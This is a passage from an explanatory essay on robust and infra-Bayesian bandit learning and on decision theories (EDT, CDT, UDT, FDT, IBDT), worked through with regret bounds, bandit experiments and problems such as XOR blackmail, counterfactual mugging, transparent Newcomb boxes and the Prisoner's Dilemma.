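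Robust bandits with a small number of arms need no new algorithm. The arm with the best worst-case value would have earned at least *V*\* a round on average, because every distribution the adversary could have picked lies in that arm's credal set. The best fixed arm in hindsight would have earned at least as much. Exp3's average reward comes close to that of the best fixed arm, so it also comes close to *V*\* or exceeds it. New methods are necessary when there are very many or infinitely many arms.

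### What learners can achieve

For infinitely many arms, Kosoy assumes that each hypothesis consists of linear equations about the average outcome, such as the fixed total of beach and cinema trips. Her algorithm keeps the hypotheses that fit the data so far and chooses the one with the highest worst-case value, so it is pessimistic about the adversary but optimistic about which hypothesis is true. It plays the best arm for that hypothesis until the outcomes let it narrow the set, then chooses again. If the chosen hypothesis is accurate enough, the learner earns that worst-case value. If not, the lower rewards rule out many hypotheses at once.

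Her regret bound grows as √*T* and as the square of the number of unknown parameters. It also depends on the angle at which the credal sets meet the boundary of the possible outcomes. As that angle shrinks, the equations become more like inequalities, and learning can become much slower. In one family of problems with *D*-dimensional arms, any learner's regret in this limit grows at least as fast as *T* to the power (*D* − 3)/(*D* − 1). At *D* = 21 that is *T*^0.9, close to the linear growth in regret that comes from not learning at all.

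Appel and Kosoy derive bounds for a much wider range of robust problems, including reinforcement learning in which an "arm" is a policy for a whole episode. Part of their method works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that bets against the market when the market's forecasts don't fit the hypothesis. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. The market therefore can't keep making forecasts that conflict with a true hypothesis, because that hypothesis's bettor would eventually hold more than the total wealth. Another, pessimistic bettor profits if the market overestimates rewards.

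Neither work shows how to do the calculations efficiently. Kosoy and Pathak do this for a special case in which the arms and the outcomes each form a ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that avoids the problematic angles. Their learner runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem and the number of rounds.

The first version of their learner plays one arm for a long block of rounds and averages the outcomes. It keeps an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of arm and outcome it has learned to expect, and picks the arm whose worst expected outcome is best. If a block's average falls outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges it. This can happen only a logarithmic number of times, and the regret is of order *T*^(2/3). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found an improved version that ends a block as soon as the outcomes are surprising enough, which reduces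 the regret to order √*T*. Over a million rounds, *T*^(2/3) is 10,000 and √*T* is 1,000.

| Result | Problem | Order of regret | Polynomial-time learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Linear equations, many arms | √*T*, times the square of the number of parameters | Not studied |
| Appel and Kosoy | Linear equations, many arms | √*T*, times the number of parameters | Not studied |
| Appel and Kosoy | Robust reinforcement learning in episodes | √*T*, where the earlier bound was *T*^(2/3) | Open |
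| Kosoy and Pathak | Linear equations, with arms and outcomes in balls | √*T* | Yes |

No learner can improve on √*T* regret in the last case by more than logarithmic factors, because that case includes an ordinary bandit problem with the same lower bound.

Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex (the shape made by all probability distributions over a finite set) instead of a ball, if the arms form a general polytope (a many-dimensional solid with flat faces), or if the equations involve the arm in a more complicated way. In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even when you know the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best arm is easy once you know the hypothesis, but learning is still hard.

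### Which predictors these results cover

Newcomb's problem fits Kosoy and Pathak's special case if the arms are policies. Suppose the learner one-boxes with a probability *p* that it chooses, and the predictor fills the box with probability *a* + *bp*, with *a* and *b* unknown to the learner. With prizes of 10 and 5, the average reward is 10(*a* + *bp*) + 5(1 − *p*). This is linear in *p*, and the possible policies form an interval, which is a one-dimensional ball. The learner can therefore find out whether *b* exceeds 1/2, in which case it should always one-box. If the predictor draws independently from the learner's policy, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, so this learner one-boxes where the value-based learners ended up two-boxing.

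If the arms are single acts, the same method fails against an independent draw. The chance of a full box depends on *p*, so a hypothesis about each act separately would have to allow any chance from 0 to 1. The worst-case value would then be 5, from two-boxing.

| What the predictor responds to | Arms are acts | Arms are policies or long plans |
|---|---|---|
| The act the learner takes | Covered | Covered |
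| The probabilities in this round's policy | Only as a forecast that could be anything | Covered |
| The learner's last act | Only as a forecast that could be anything | Covered, if each plan lasts many rounds |
| The learner's whole program, including how it picks arms | Only as a forecast that could be anything | Only as a forecast that could be anything |

The last row differs because the possible outcomes in a robust bandit depend on the current arm, while this predictor makes the same forecast whichever policy the learner is trying. The learner's worst-case guarantee still holds, but it is only 5 a round.

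Linear equations also can't express every useful constraint. If you know only that a predictor's accuracy is between 0.5 and 0.9, you have an inequality. The only outcome here is a full or empty box, so the only number to constrain is the probability that the box is full, and a linear equation either fixes that number or leaves it unconstrained. Exp3 can still handle the problem if you have only a few policies to compare.

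### Two bandit experiments

Aryal and colleagues tested their infra-Bayesian program on two bandits with two arms each. In the first, each arm gives a reward of 1 or 0, and an unknown mechanism sets new probabilities each round. The agent knows only that the probability of a 1 is between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. Arm 2 has the better worst case, so the agent always pulls it and averages at least 0.4 per round.

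Aryal and colleagues compared the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian agents, each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. A Bayesian agent that is sure arm 1 is better always pulls arm 1. If arm 1 yields 0.3 and arm 2 yields 0.8, it loses 0.5 a round compared with the better arm. The infra-Bayesian agent loses at most 0.3 a round, which happens when arm 1 yields 0.7 and arm 2 yields 0.4.

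The comparison is weak evidence about Bayesians in general. As Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed probabilities would also pull arm 2, because arm 2's average chance of a reward is 0.6 and arm 1's is 0.5. The experiment does show that a Bayesian needs a prior, which the stated ranges don't supply, and that a bad prior can substantially reduce its reward.

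In the second experiment, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the arm that gives 1 more often also occasionally gives −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to which arm gives 1 more often, but has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents in the table always pull the arm that currently looks best.

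| Worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 0.04 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 9.6 | 144 | 0.04 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 609.6 | 960 | 0.65 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 0.4 | 4.8 | 0.015 |

The regret figures fit runs of 100 rounds in which each pull of the trap has a 1% chance of yielding −1,000. Each pull of the trap then adds 9.6 to expected regret, so a median of 9.6 means one pull and 609.6 means about 63. In a safe world, each pull of the lower-reward arm adds 0.4, so a median of 39.6 means that the infra-Bayesian agent pulled that arm 99 times out of 100.

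The Bayesian with the wrong prior still had a true hypothesis, since it gave the risky world a probability of 0.01. A single loss of 1,000 would have proved that the world was risky, but with a 1% chance of a loss per pull, it takes 69 pulls to have an even chance of seeing one. The experiment therefore tests a bad prior combined with slow evidence, rather than the lack of a true hypothesis.

The failure also requires quite an extreme prior. Once the agent knows which arm gives a reward more often, that arm is worth 0.7 − 10*q* on average, where *q* is the probability that the world is risky. The other arm is worth 0.3. A Bayesian therefore avoids the possible trap whenever *q* is above 0.04, so an even prior would have produced the same cautious behaviour as the worst-case rule.

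### The price of pessimism

The same 4% figure is the break-even point in the trap bandit. If more than 4% of worlds are risky, an agent does better on average by avoiding the arm that gives rewards more often, and if fewer are, it does worse. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids that arm in either case, because it assigns no probability to the risky world and so can't take its rarity into account. This policy is reasonable if you have no idea how common risky worlds are or if a catastrophe is worse than its assigned loss, but wasteful if you have good evidence that nearly all worlds are safe.

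Pessimism can also lead to two-boxing against a good predictor. Suppose the prizes are 10 and 5 and the predictor's accuracy is between 0.5 and 0.9. One-boxing then averages at least 5 and two-boxing at least 6, so a worst-case agent two-boxes. If the accuracy is in fact always 0.9, the agent averages 6 a round, while one-boxing would average 9.

In the bandit with known ranges, Aryal and colleagues' agent never switches to arm 1, even if that arm keeps giving higher rewards. Its regret against the better arm can therefore grow in proportion to the number of rounds, as they acknowledge. They defend this behavior as correct under Knightian uncertainty, because an adversary might make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its reward when the agent switches. The agent has no regret by the worst-case benchmark, since its average reward is always at least 0.4.

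That defence is too strong, because Exp3 offers nearly the same protection and can also learn. Over 10,000 rounds with two arms, a standard bound puts its expected regret against the best fixed arm at about 310. It therefore averages at least 0.369 per round, even against an adversary that reacts. If arm 1 gives a reward of 0.7 throughout and arm 2 gives 0.4, Exp3 collects at least 6,690 on average, while the agent that sticks to arm 2 collects about 4,000.

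Infra-Bayesian theory allows an agent to learn from good results. Several partial hypotheses can be true at once, and Appel and Kosoy point out that a learner with low regret on all of them earns, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable true one guarantees. The program in the experiment had only one hypothesis, which covered the full range for both arms. A learner that also considered the hypothesis that arm 1 pays 0.7 on average would try arm 1 and keep choosing it as long as it paid that much.

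## When you observe something before choosing

In Newcomb's problem you see nothing useful before you choose, so the predictor only has to forecast one act. In other problems, the predictor forecasts what you would do if you saw something in particular, such as a letter or a full box, and the forecast can affect whether you see it. The best policy may then include an act that looks like a mistake when you have to carry it out.

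### A letter about termites

Suppose you hear a rumour that your house has termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. You give the rumour a 1% chance of being true. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether it is true, and also forecasts without error whether you would pay $1,000 if you received a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter if exactly one of these statements holds:

- You have no termites, and you will pay.
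- You have termites, and you will not pay.

The predictor explains this rule in the letter and asks for the money. Decision theorists call the problem XOR blackmail, after XOR, the logical term for "exactly one of the two".

If the letter has arrived, EDT recommends paying, because you have no termites and lose only $1,000 given that you pay, but you have termites and lose $1,000,000 given that you refuse. CDT recommends refusing, because paying can't remove termites and costs $1,000 whether you have them or not.

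The two policies compare as follows:

| | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| You would pay | Letter; you lose $1,000 | No letter; you lose $1,000,000 | −$10,990 |
| You would refuse | No letter; you lose nothing | Letter; you lose $1,000,000 | −$10,000 |

Both kinds of people have termites equally often, so a policy of paying just costs $990 more on average. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives an earlier version with higher stakes. An AI system that trades stocks faces a 0.4% chance of losing $150 million in a scandal, and the predictor asks for $100 million. The system loses $100.2 million on average if its policy is to pay, and $0.6 million if its policy is to refuse.

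A follower of EDT might answer that, among people who get the letter, those who pay are far richer than those who refuse. This is true only because the predictor writes to payers when their houses are sound and to refusers when their houses are infested. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) points out that self-knowledge doesn't help EDT here either. Eells's metatickle defence assumes that your act stops being evidence once you know your own beliefs and desires, but the predictor's rule makes paying a sign of a sound house however well you know yourself.

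EDT would recommend refusing if you chose a policy before any letter came, since having the policy is no evidence about termites. The trouble comes from conditioning on the letter first. In updateless decision theory (UDT), you instead find the policy with the highest expected utility under the probabilities you held before observing anything, then do what it prescribes for what you see. Soares and Fallenstein credit Wei Dai with the idea of selecting whole policies.

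Functional decision theory (FDT), in which you choose as if you controlled your decision procedure's output wherever it runs, usually gives the same answer. If you imagine refusing, you also imagine the predictor forecasting it, so the chance of a letter falls from 99% to 1%. The chance of termites stays the same, so you refuse.

IBDT also recommends refusing. As in Newcomb's problem, the model includes the policy that the predictor expects, and it assigns zero probability wherever your act contradicts that policy. The loss is 0 for losing nothing, 0.001 for losing $1,000 and 1 for losing $1,000,000.

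| | Predictor expects payment | Predictor expects refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| You would pay | 0.01099 | 0 | 0.01099 |
| You would refuse | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The 0 in the top row comes from two branches. In 99% of cases there are no termites and no letter, so the loss is 0. In the other 1% the letter arrives and you pay, which contradicts the forecast, so that branch disappears. In the bottom row, the predictor expects payment and sends the letter in 99% of cases, but you refuse, which contradicts the forecast. In the remaining 1% the house has termites and no letter arrives.

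### A coin that has already landed

CDT does well against the letter, but both CDT and EDT fail in counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $100. On tails, it gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on heads, and nothing otherwise. The coin has landed heads.

Paying now costs $100 and brings you nothing, so both EDT and CDT recommend refusing. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying is worth

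0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth $0. Under UDT and FDT you therefore pay, even though you know that you are in the branch where paying loses money. The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. If its forecast is right with probability *R* whichever policy you have, paying is the better policy when *R* is above 0.505.

The answer depends on which probabilities you count as coming before the observation. If your earlier probability of heads was *h*, paying is the better policy when 10,000(1 − *h*) > 100*h*, which means *h* is below about 0.990. Once you have seen the coin land heads, your probability of heads is 1, so a critic of UDT can fairly ask why you should act on a probability you no longer hold.

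One answer is that people face problems like this without any supernatural predictor. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives an equivalent card game. Alice gets a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then estimates the probability that it is high. Alice wants his estimate as low as possible. Suppose the cards are equally likely and she loses $100 times the square of his estimate.

Alice does better on average if she hides her card whether it is high or low. Bob's estimate is then always 1/2, and she always loses $25. If she would show a low card, she loses nothing when the card is low, because showing it brings Bob's estimate to 0. But Bob can then infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses $100 when it is high, which makes her average loss $50. To keep a high card secret, she therefore has to hide a low card too, even though showing it would save her $25.

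IBDT recommends paying in counterfactual mugging. If the loss runs from 0 for gaining $10,000 to 1 for losing $100, breaking even has a loss of about 0.990.

| | Predictor expects payment | Predictor expects refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| You would pay | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| You would refuse | 0 | 0.990 | 0.990 |

A loss of 0.5 on this scale corresponds to the $4,950 average.

### Updating without dropping the other branch

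An infra-Bayesian agent also updates on what it sees, but it still has a reason to pay after the coin lands heads, because its update records how much it would have received in the branches that didn't happen.

Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy explain this with another coin flip. You see how a fair coin lands and then call "heads" or "tails". The environment is either Copy or Reverse, and you have no probabilities for the two. In Copy, you get 1 for calling the side that shows and 0 otherwise. In Reverse, you get 0.5 on tails whatever you call, but on heads you get 1 for calling "tails" and 0 for calling "heads". You have already decided to call "tails" on tails, which helps in Copy and makes no difference in Reverse.

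The table shows the expected reward for each call on heads. The first number in each sum comes from the tails branch.

| Your call on heads | Copy | Reverse | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The best plan is to call "tails" either way. If you forgot the tails branch after seeing heads, both calls would have a worst case of 0, so you would have no reason to stick to the plan. If you instead keep the 0.5 and the 0.25, you still prefer "tails".

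In counterfactual mugging, an agent that sees heads still counts the loss from the tails branch, which is 0 if the predictor expects payment and 0.495 if it expects refusal. Adding the losses from the heads branch gives the figures in the earlier table, so the agent still pays.

The forum post *belief functions and decision theory* states a theorem that this kind of update is dynamically consistent, meaning that whatever the agent observes, it ranks its remaining options as it would have ranked them at the start. The update requires the agent to know what it would have done in every other branch, which the post describes as a theoretical standard that real agents don't meet.

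### When you can see into both boxes

Now suppose that both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. You can see whether the large box holds $1,000,000 before deciding whether to take the $1,000 as well. A policy has to say what you would do in each case, which gives four deterministic policies. The predictor might follow one of three rules:

- **Empty-box rule.** It leaves the large box empty if it forecasts that you would two-box on seeing it empty, and fills it otherwise.
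- **Full-box rule.** It fills the large box if it forecasts that you would one-box on seeing it full, and leaves it empty otherwise.
- **Full-box rule with errors.** It follows the full-box rule, except that it also fills the box with a small probability *ε* for people who would two-box on seeing it full.

The table gives the average payoff of each policy, with *ε* = 0.01 in the last column.

| If empty / if full | Empty-box rule | Full-box rule | Full-box rule with errors |
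|---|---|---|---|
| One-box / one-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One-box / two-box | $1,001,000 | $0 | $10,010 |
| Two-box / one-box | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box / two-box | $1,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

EDT and CDT both recommend two-boxing whatever you see, because you already know the contents and two-boxing adds $1,000. Their followers get the payoffs in the bottom row, so one-boxers can ask followers of EDT, as well as those of CDT, "Why ain'cha rich?" With a perfect predictor, the observation may already rule out one of the acts. EDT then leaves the value of that act undefined, so its recommendation assumes some chance of error, however small.

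Many people who one-box in the standard problem are not reasoning as EDT does. When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, many of the one-boxers argued from the benefits of being committed to one-boxing, and agreed after some discussion that this reasoning also favoured one-boxing with transparent boxes.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the full-box rule to a problem of Derek Parfit's. You are dying in a desert, and a driver who is very good at detecting lies will take you to the city only if you will pay her $1,000 once you arrive. By then, paying brings you no further benefit, so EDT and CDT recommend keeping the money. The driver can tell that you wouldn't pay, so she leaves you behind. Many people think you should pay the driver but take both transparent boxes, although the two problems have the same structure.

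For a predictor that is 99% accurate about both one-boxers and two-boxers, Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that FDT values one-boxing on a full box at about $990,000 and two-boxing at about $11,000. An FDT agent uses these values even when it can see the million, because it evaluates two-boxing by supposing that its decision procedure recommends it, and in that case the predictor would probably have left the box empty.

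### IBDT and the transparent boxes

Brittany Gelb's series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* applies IBDT to all three rules. In the next two tables, each row is your policy and each column is the policy the predictor expects. "One/two" means one-boxing if the large box is empty and two-boxing if it is full. The loss falls linearly from 1 for $0 to 0 for $1,001,000, so it is about 0.999 for $1,000 and 0.001 for $1,000,000. A dash marks a contradiction, where all the probability vanishes and the loss is 0.

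Under the empty-box rule, IBDT finds the best policy:

| Your policy | one/one | one/two | two/one | two/two | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one/one | 0.001 | – | – | – | 0.001 |
| one/two | – | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| two/one | 0.001 | – | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| two/two | – | 0 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

If the predictor expects you to two-box when you see an empty box, it shows you an empty box. If you one-box instead, you contradict the prediction, so this case cannot occur and only the cases with a full box remain.

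Under the full-box rule, IBDT fails:

| Your policy | one/one | one/two | two/one | two/two | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one/one | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | – | 1 |
| one/two | – | 1 | – | – | 1 |
| two/one | 0.001 | – | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| two/two | – | – | – | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The policies two/one and two/two tie, although the first is really worth $1,000,000 and the second $1,000. Suppose your policy is two/one but the model's predictor expects two/two. It leaves the box empty, and you take both boxes, as it expected. One-boxing on a full box would prove the forecast wrong, but you never see a full box. The mistaken forecast therefore remains possible in the model, and the worst-case rule values two/one at the $1,000 you would get under that forecast.

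A small error rate lets the mistake show. With *ε* = 0.01, a predictor that expects two/two still fills the box 1% of the time. If your policy is two/one, you then one-box, and that history's probability drops to zero. This doesn't help in a single round, because two/two has a loss of 0 in that same 1% of cases. Both policies have a worst-case loss of 0.99 × 0.999, or 0.989.

The loss of probability compounds over several rounds. A history in which the predictor wrongly expects two/two in all *n* rounds keeps only 0.99^*n* of its probability. The predictor in the model can reduce this loss by making the mistake in only some rounds, and the table accounts for that.

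| Rounds | Worst-case average loss, two/one | Worst-case average loss, two/two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 2 | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 10 | 0.903 | 0.989 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.989 |
| 1,000 | 0.037 | 0.989 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.989 |

As the number of rounds grows, the figure for two/one approaches 0.001, the true loss from receiving $1,000,000 every time. The agent therefore one-boxes when it sees a full box if it expects to play enough rounds.

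The original version of infra-Bayesianism, in which departing from the expected policy brings infinite reward, needs only one round, because a 1% chance of infinite reward is enough to exclude a mistaken forecast. But with a perfect predictor that chance is zero, so the infinite reward makes no difference.

### Pseudocausality

Pseudocausality is the condition that separates these cases. A problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy *π*\* such that anyone following a worse policy has some chance of reaching a situation where that policy differs from *π*\*.

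The full-box rule violates this condition. If *π*\* is two/one, the policy two/two differs from it only on seeing a full box, which never happens under two/two. The condition fails in the same way for the other optimal policy, one/one, when compared with one/two. With errors, people who would two-box on a full box sometimes see a full box, so the condition holds.

The other problems are also pseudocausal. People who would pay the blackmailer receive letters, people who would refuse the $100 see heads, and people who would two-box on an empty box see empty boxes. *Belief functions and decision theory* explains that a perfect predictor causes no difficulty when you have to make a bad situation worse to prevent it, as with the empty box. It does cause difficulty when you have to make a good situation worse so that it can arise, because a false forecast then keeps you out of the situation where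 you could disprove it.

A theorem in Gelb's series concerns an agent that plays a pseudocausal problem repeatedly. As the agent becomes more patient, the lowest worst-case loss in the infra-Bayesian model approaches the lowest true loss, *L*\*, and any sequence of policies that becomes optimal in the model also becomes optimal in the real problem.

The proof bounds the model's loss from both sides. The loss can't be lower than *L*\*, because the model allows for every forecast being correct, and in that case each policy has its true loss. For the upper bound, suppose the agent follows *π*\* in every round.

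1. If no probability vanishes in a round, the predictor must expect a policy that agrees with *π*\* in every situation that arises. By pseudocausality, that policy is also optimal, so the agent's loss in that round is *L*\*.
2. The loss can therefore exceed *L*\* only in rounds where some probability vanishes. There are finitely many cases to consider, so at most some fixed fraction *c* < 1 survives each such round.
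3. After *m* bad rounds, at most *c*^*m* of the probability is left. If *m* is large, almost no loss remains. If *m* is small, a few bad rounds hardly affect a patient agent's average.

With a 1% error rate, *c* is 0.99. In the table, the worst case for 1,000 rounds has about 98 bad rounds, after which about 37% of the probability remains.

The theorem gives no guarantee for a small number of rounds, and someone dying in the desert can't repeat the choice. Even with many rounds, convergence can be very slow. When the error rate *ε* is small and the number of rounds *n* is much larger than 1/*ε*, the worst-case average loss of two/one is roughly 0.37/(*εn*), until it gets close to 0.001. If the predictor makes one error in a million, the agent needs about 7 million rounds to bring this loss down to 0.05. Real predictors are never perfect, so exact violations of pseudocausality may be rare,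 but a nearly perfect predictor causes almost the same difficulty in practice.

The worst-case rule doesn't cause this failure. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* also describes "acausal" hypotheses, in which the modeller specifies directly what can happen under each whole policy. For the full-box rule, the modeller would write that two/one leads to a full box and two/two to an empty one. Maximin then picks the right policy, and with only one such hypothesis it always agrees with UDT. The agent loses the ability to tie the forecast to its policy purely through contradictions between the forecast and its acts.

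### Choosing afresh or committing in advance

Game theorists have long distinguished between a strategy that is best as a whole and one that remains best at every point you might reach. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' strategies also form an equilibrium in every part of the game that could be played on its own. You can often find such an equilibrium by working backwards from the last move.

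We can treat the full-box rule as a game in which the predictor wants the large box to be full if and only if you one-box. It fills the box or leaves it empty, and you choose after seeing which. Whatever you see, two-boxing gets you $1,000 more than one-boxing, so you will two-box. The predictor therefore leaves the box empty, and you get $1,000. If you could commit beforehand to one-boxing when the box is full, you would get $1,000,000.

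Soares and Fallenstein give a more familiar example. A researcher can release a computer virus that will cost her and an AI trading system at least $150 million each unless the system pays her $100 million within a day. She can read the system's code and will release the virus only if she is sure that the system will pay. Once the virus is out, paying $100 million is better than losing at least $150 million, so a system that follows CDT pays. The researcher can foresee this, so she releases the virus. She would not release it if the system were going to refuse.

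Refusal and restraint form a Nash equilibrium in this example, because neither side would gain by changing only its own strategy. The equilibrium isn't subgame perfect, because refusing would be a mistake if the virus were ever released. In the full-box game, no Nash equilibrium has you actually facing a full box and one-boxing, because you would gain $1,000 by taking both boxes, so that outcome requires commitment.

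Under UDT, you act as if you had always been committed to the best policy. The table shows the average payoffs, with *ε* = 0.01 in the last row.

| Problem | EDT | CDT | UDT and FDT | IBDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR blackmail | −$10,990 | −$10,000 | −$10,000 | −$10,000 |
| Counterfactual mugging | $0 | $0 | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Empty-box rule | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Full-box rule | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 or $1,000,000 (a tie) |
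| Full-box rule with errors | $11,000 | $11,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000, with enough rounds |

UDT and FDT do best on these problems, but each requires something hard to supply. *Embedded Agency* notes that UDT makes sense only if your earlier self could foresee every situation you might face. FDT requires a map of what would change if your decision procedure gave a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody knows how to work out such a map from observation and experiment, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. In IBDT, contradictions partly replace the map, and a learner can test a hypothesis about the predictor against what it sees.

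### Whether to follow the best policy regardless

Yudkowsky and Soares think that you should one-box when you can see that the box is full, even if the predictor is perfect. Followers of EDT and CDT would commit to one-boxing if they had advance notice, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit to an act, it is also rational to behave as though you had committed. They add that a rational agent should never expect free information to harm her, whereas a follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing the boxes. They rely most on the fact that people who follow FDT end up with more money.

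Causalists can reply, as they do in Newcomb's problem, that the best policy may not recommend the best act. Some causalists, including Joyce, accept that a rational person may follow CDT in the present problem and still want to stop following it in future ones. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a theory which advises its followers to abandon it is a poor candidate for the correct theory of rational choice.

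Kosoy's objection is different. She values consistency between plans and acts, and her own theory gives up part of ordinary Bayesian updating to get it. But she thinks full updatelessness goes too far, because it can require an agent to follow a policy after seeing something its assumptions rule out. In her view, a learner should then discard the hypothesis that ruled out the observation and act on the rest, so she leans towards accepting IBDT's failure under the full-box rule.

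Kosoy's view also affects which problems count as fair tests. A problem can reward people for choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet, but that doesn't make alphabetical choice rational. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the predictor responds only to what you would do, not to how you decide, and by that standard the full-box rule is fair. Kosoy would also require pseudocausality, because agents can't be expected to learn the best policy without it.

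Her argument about impossible observations seems too broad. Under the empty-box rule, IBDT itself tells you to one-box in front of an empty box, which a perfect predictor would never show to someone with that policy. Her point about learning is stronger. Under the full-box rule, people whose policy is two/two see an empty box and take both. People whose policy is two/one would also take both if they saw an empty box, so you can't tell from this history what someone would have done with a full box. A learner that judges its hypotheses only by what it sees and does therefore can't connect the empty box to an act it never took.

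One critic replied that he expects learning agents to solve such problems despite the difficulty. Kosoy suspects there is a theorem that they can't. Any such theorem would have to exclude learners that compare whole policies by trial and error, since they can find that two/one earns $1,000,000 and two/two earns $1,000 if the predictor responds to each round's policy. Kosoy's objection to blind trial and error is fair as a complaint about efficiency, but it doesn't show that the best policy is unlearnable.

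### When you press a different button

Kosoy has since corrected her account of what pseudocausality implies. It applies to infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning, but not in the same way to infra-Bayesian physicalism, a later theory she explained in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022). A physicalist agent treats itself as part of the universe. Its hypotheses describe the universe from outside and specify which programs run in it, possibly including its own.

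She says that a physicalist agent would one-box in a straightforward model of the repeated full-box problem. This is presumably because, when a predictor runs the agent's program to see how it would respond to a full box, that response becomes part of the universe, even if the real box stays empty. The agent then has a reason to care about its response to a full box even if it never sees one.

A physicalist agent still doesn't always agree with UDT. In one of Kosoy's examples, you press button A or button B and then face Newcomb's problem with an opaque box. The predictor fills the box only if you would one-box whichever button you pressed. You can't randomise. Under UDT, you choose a policy of one-boxing after either button and get $1,000,000.

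A physicalist agent that intends to press A may regard the version of itself that presses B as "not really me", since its own program would never press B. It may therefore treat that version's behaviour as unpredictable. One-boxing after A would no longer guarantee a full box, because the imagined agent that pressed B might two-box. In the worst case the box is empty whatever the agent does, so it may take both boxes.

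## A predictor who is another player reasoning as you do

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In one version, defecting means taking $1,000, and each player also receives $1,000,000 if the other doesn't defect. Each cell shows your payoff and then the other player's:

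| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $1,000,000; $1,000,000 | $0; $1,001,000 |
| You defect | $1,001,000; $0 | $1,000; $1,000 |

In the Prisoners' Dilemma, your payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the other player's choice in place of the forecast. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) argues that the dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each player. A forecast only has to be some evidence of what you do, and you must have no influence over it. It doesn't have to come before your choice, and nobody has to form a belief about you. One way to make a forecast is to put a replica of you in your position and see what it does. The other player is such a replica, though probably a poor one.

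### How alike you have to be

Suppose the other player makes the same choice as you with probability *s*, whichever act you choose. With the payoffs above, EDT cooperates if *s* is above 0.5005, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem.

Other payoffs can require much more similarity. Let *A* be the lone defector's payoff minus the lone cooperator's, and let *B* be the payoff from mutual cooperation minus the payoff from mutual defection. EDT then cooperates if

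*s* > *A* / (*A* + *B*)

If the payoffs are 0.75 for mutual cooperation, 0.25 for mutual defection, 1 for lone defection and 0 for lone cooperation, then *A* is 1, *B* is 0.5 and the threshold is 2/3.

With the dollar payoffs, your own choice can be enough evidence for EDT to recommend cooperating, even if all you know about the other player is that you come from the same population. Neal calculates this for a player who doesn't know what fraction of the population cooperates. Suppose your knowledge is equivalent to having seen ten people cooperate and ten defect. If you cooperate, you count as an eleventh cooperator, so the probability that the other player cooperates is 11/21. If you defect, it is 10/21. EDT values cooperating at about $524,000 and defecting at about $477,000. EDT would recommend defecting only if your knowledge were equivalent to at least 1,000 such observations, evenly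 split, because your own choice would then barely change the probability.

Eells's metatickle defence relies on your being able to examine your own beliefs and desires before you choose. Ahmed replies that doing so may not remove this correlation, because you and the other player may share a way of deliberating that involves chance. You could then know all your beliefs and desires, and which way you are leaning, without knowing what you will decide, so your decision would still be evidence about the other player's.

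### The causalist answer

Lewis would defect however alike the players were, because the other player's choice doesn't depend on his and defecting adds $1,000 either way. Neal agrees, and thinks the dilemma resembles his impersonal problem, in which the predictor makes one forecast for a whole population. In the dilemma, too, nobody has made a forecast about you in particular, since the other player's choice is just as good a forecast of what anyone else like you would do.

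The "Why ain'cha rich?" argument is weak here, as it is in the impersonal problem. If players from one population meet in random pairs, cooperators and defectors are equally likely to meet a cooperator, so defectors average $1,000 more. Cooperators average more only if players tend to meet others like themselves, and Neal again replies that you don't control which group you belong to.

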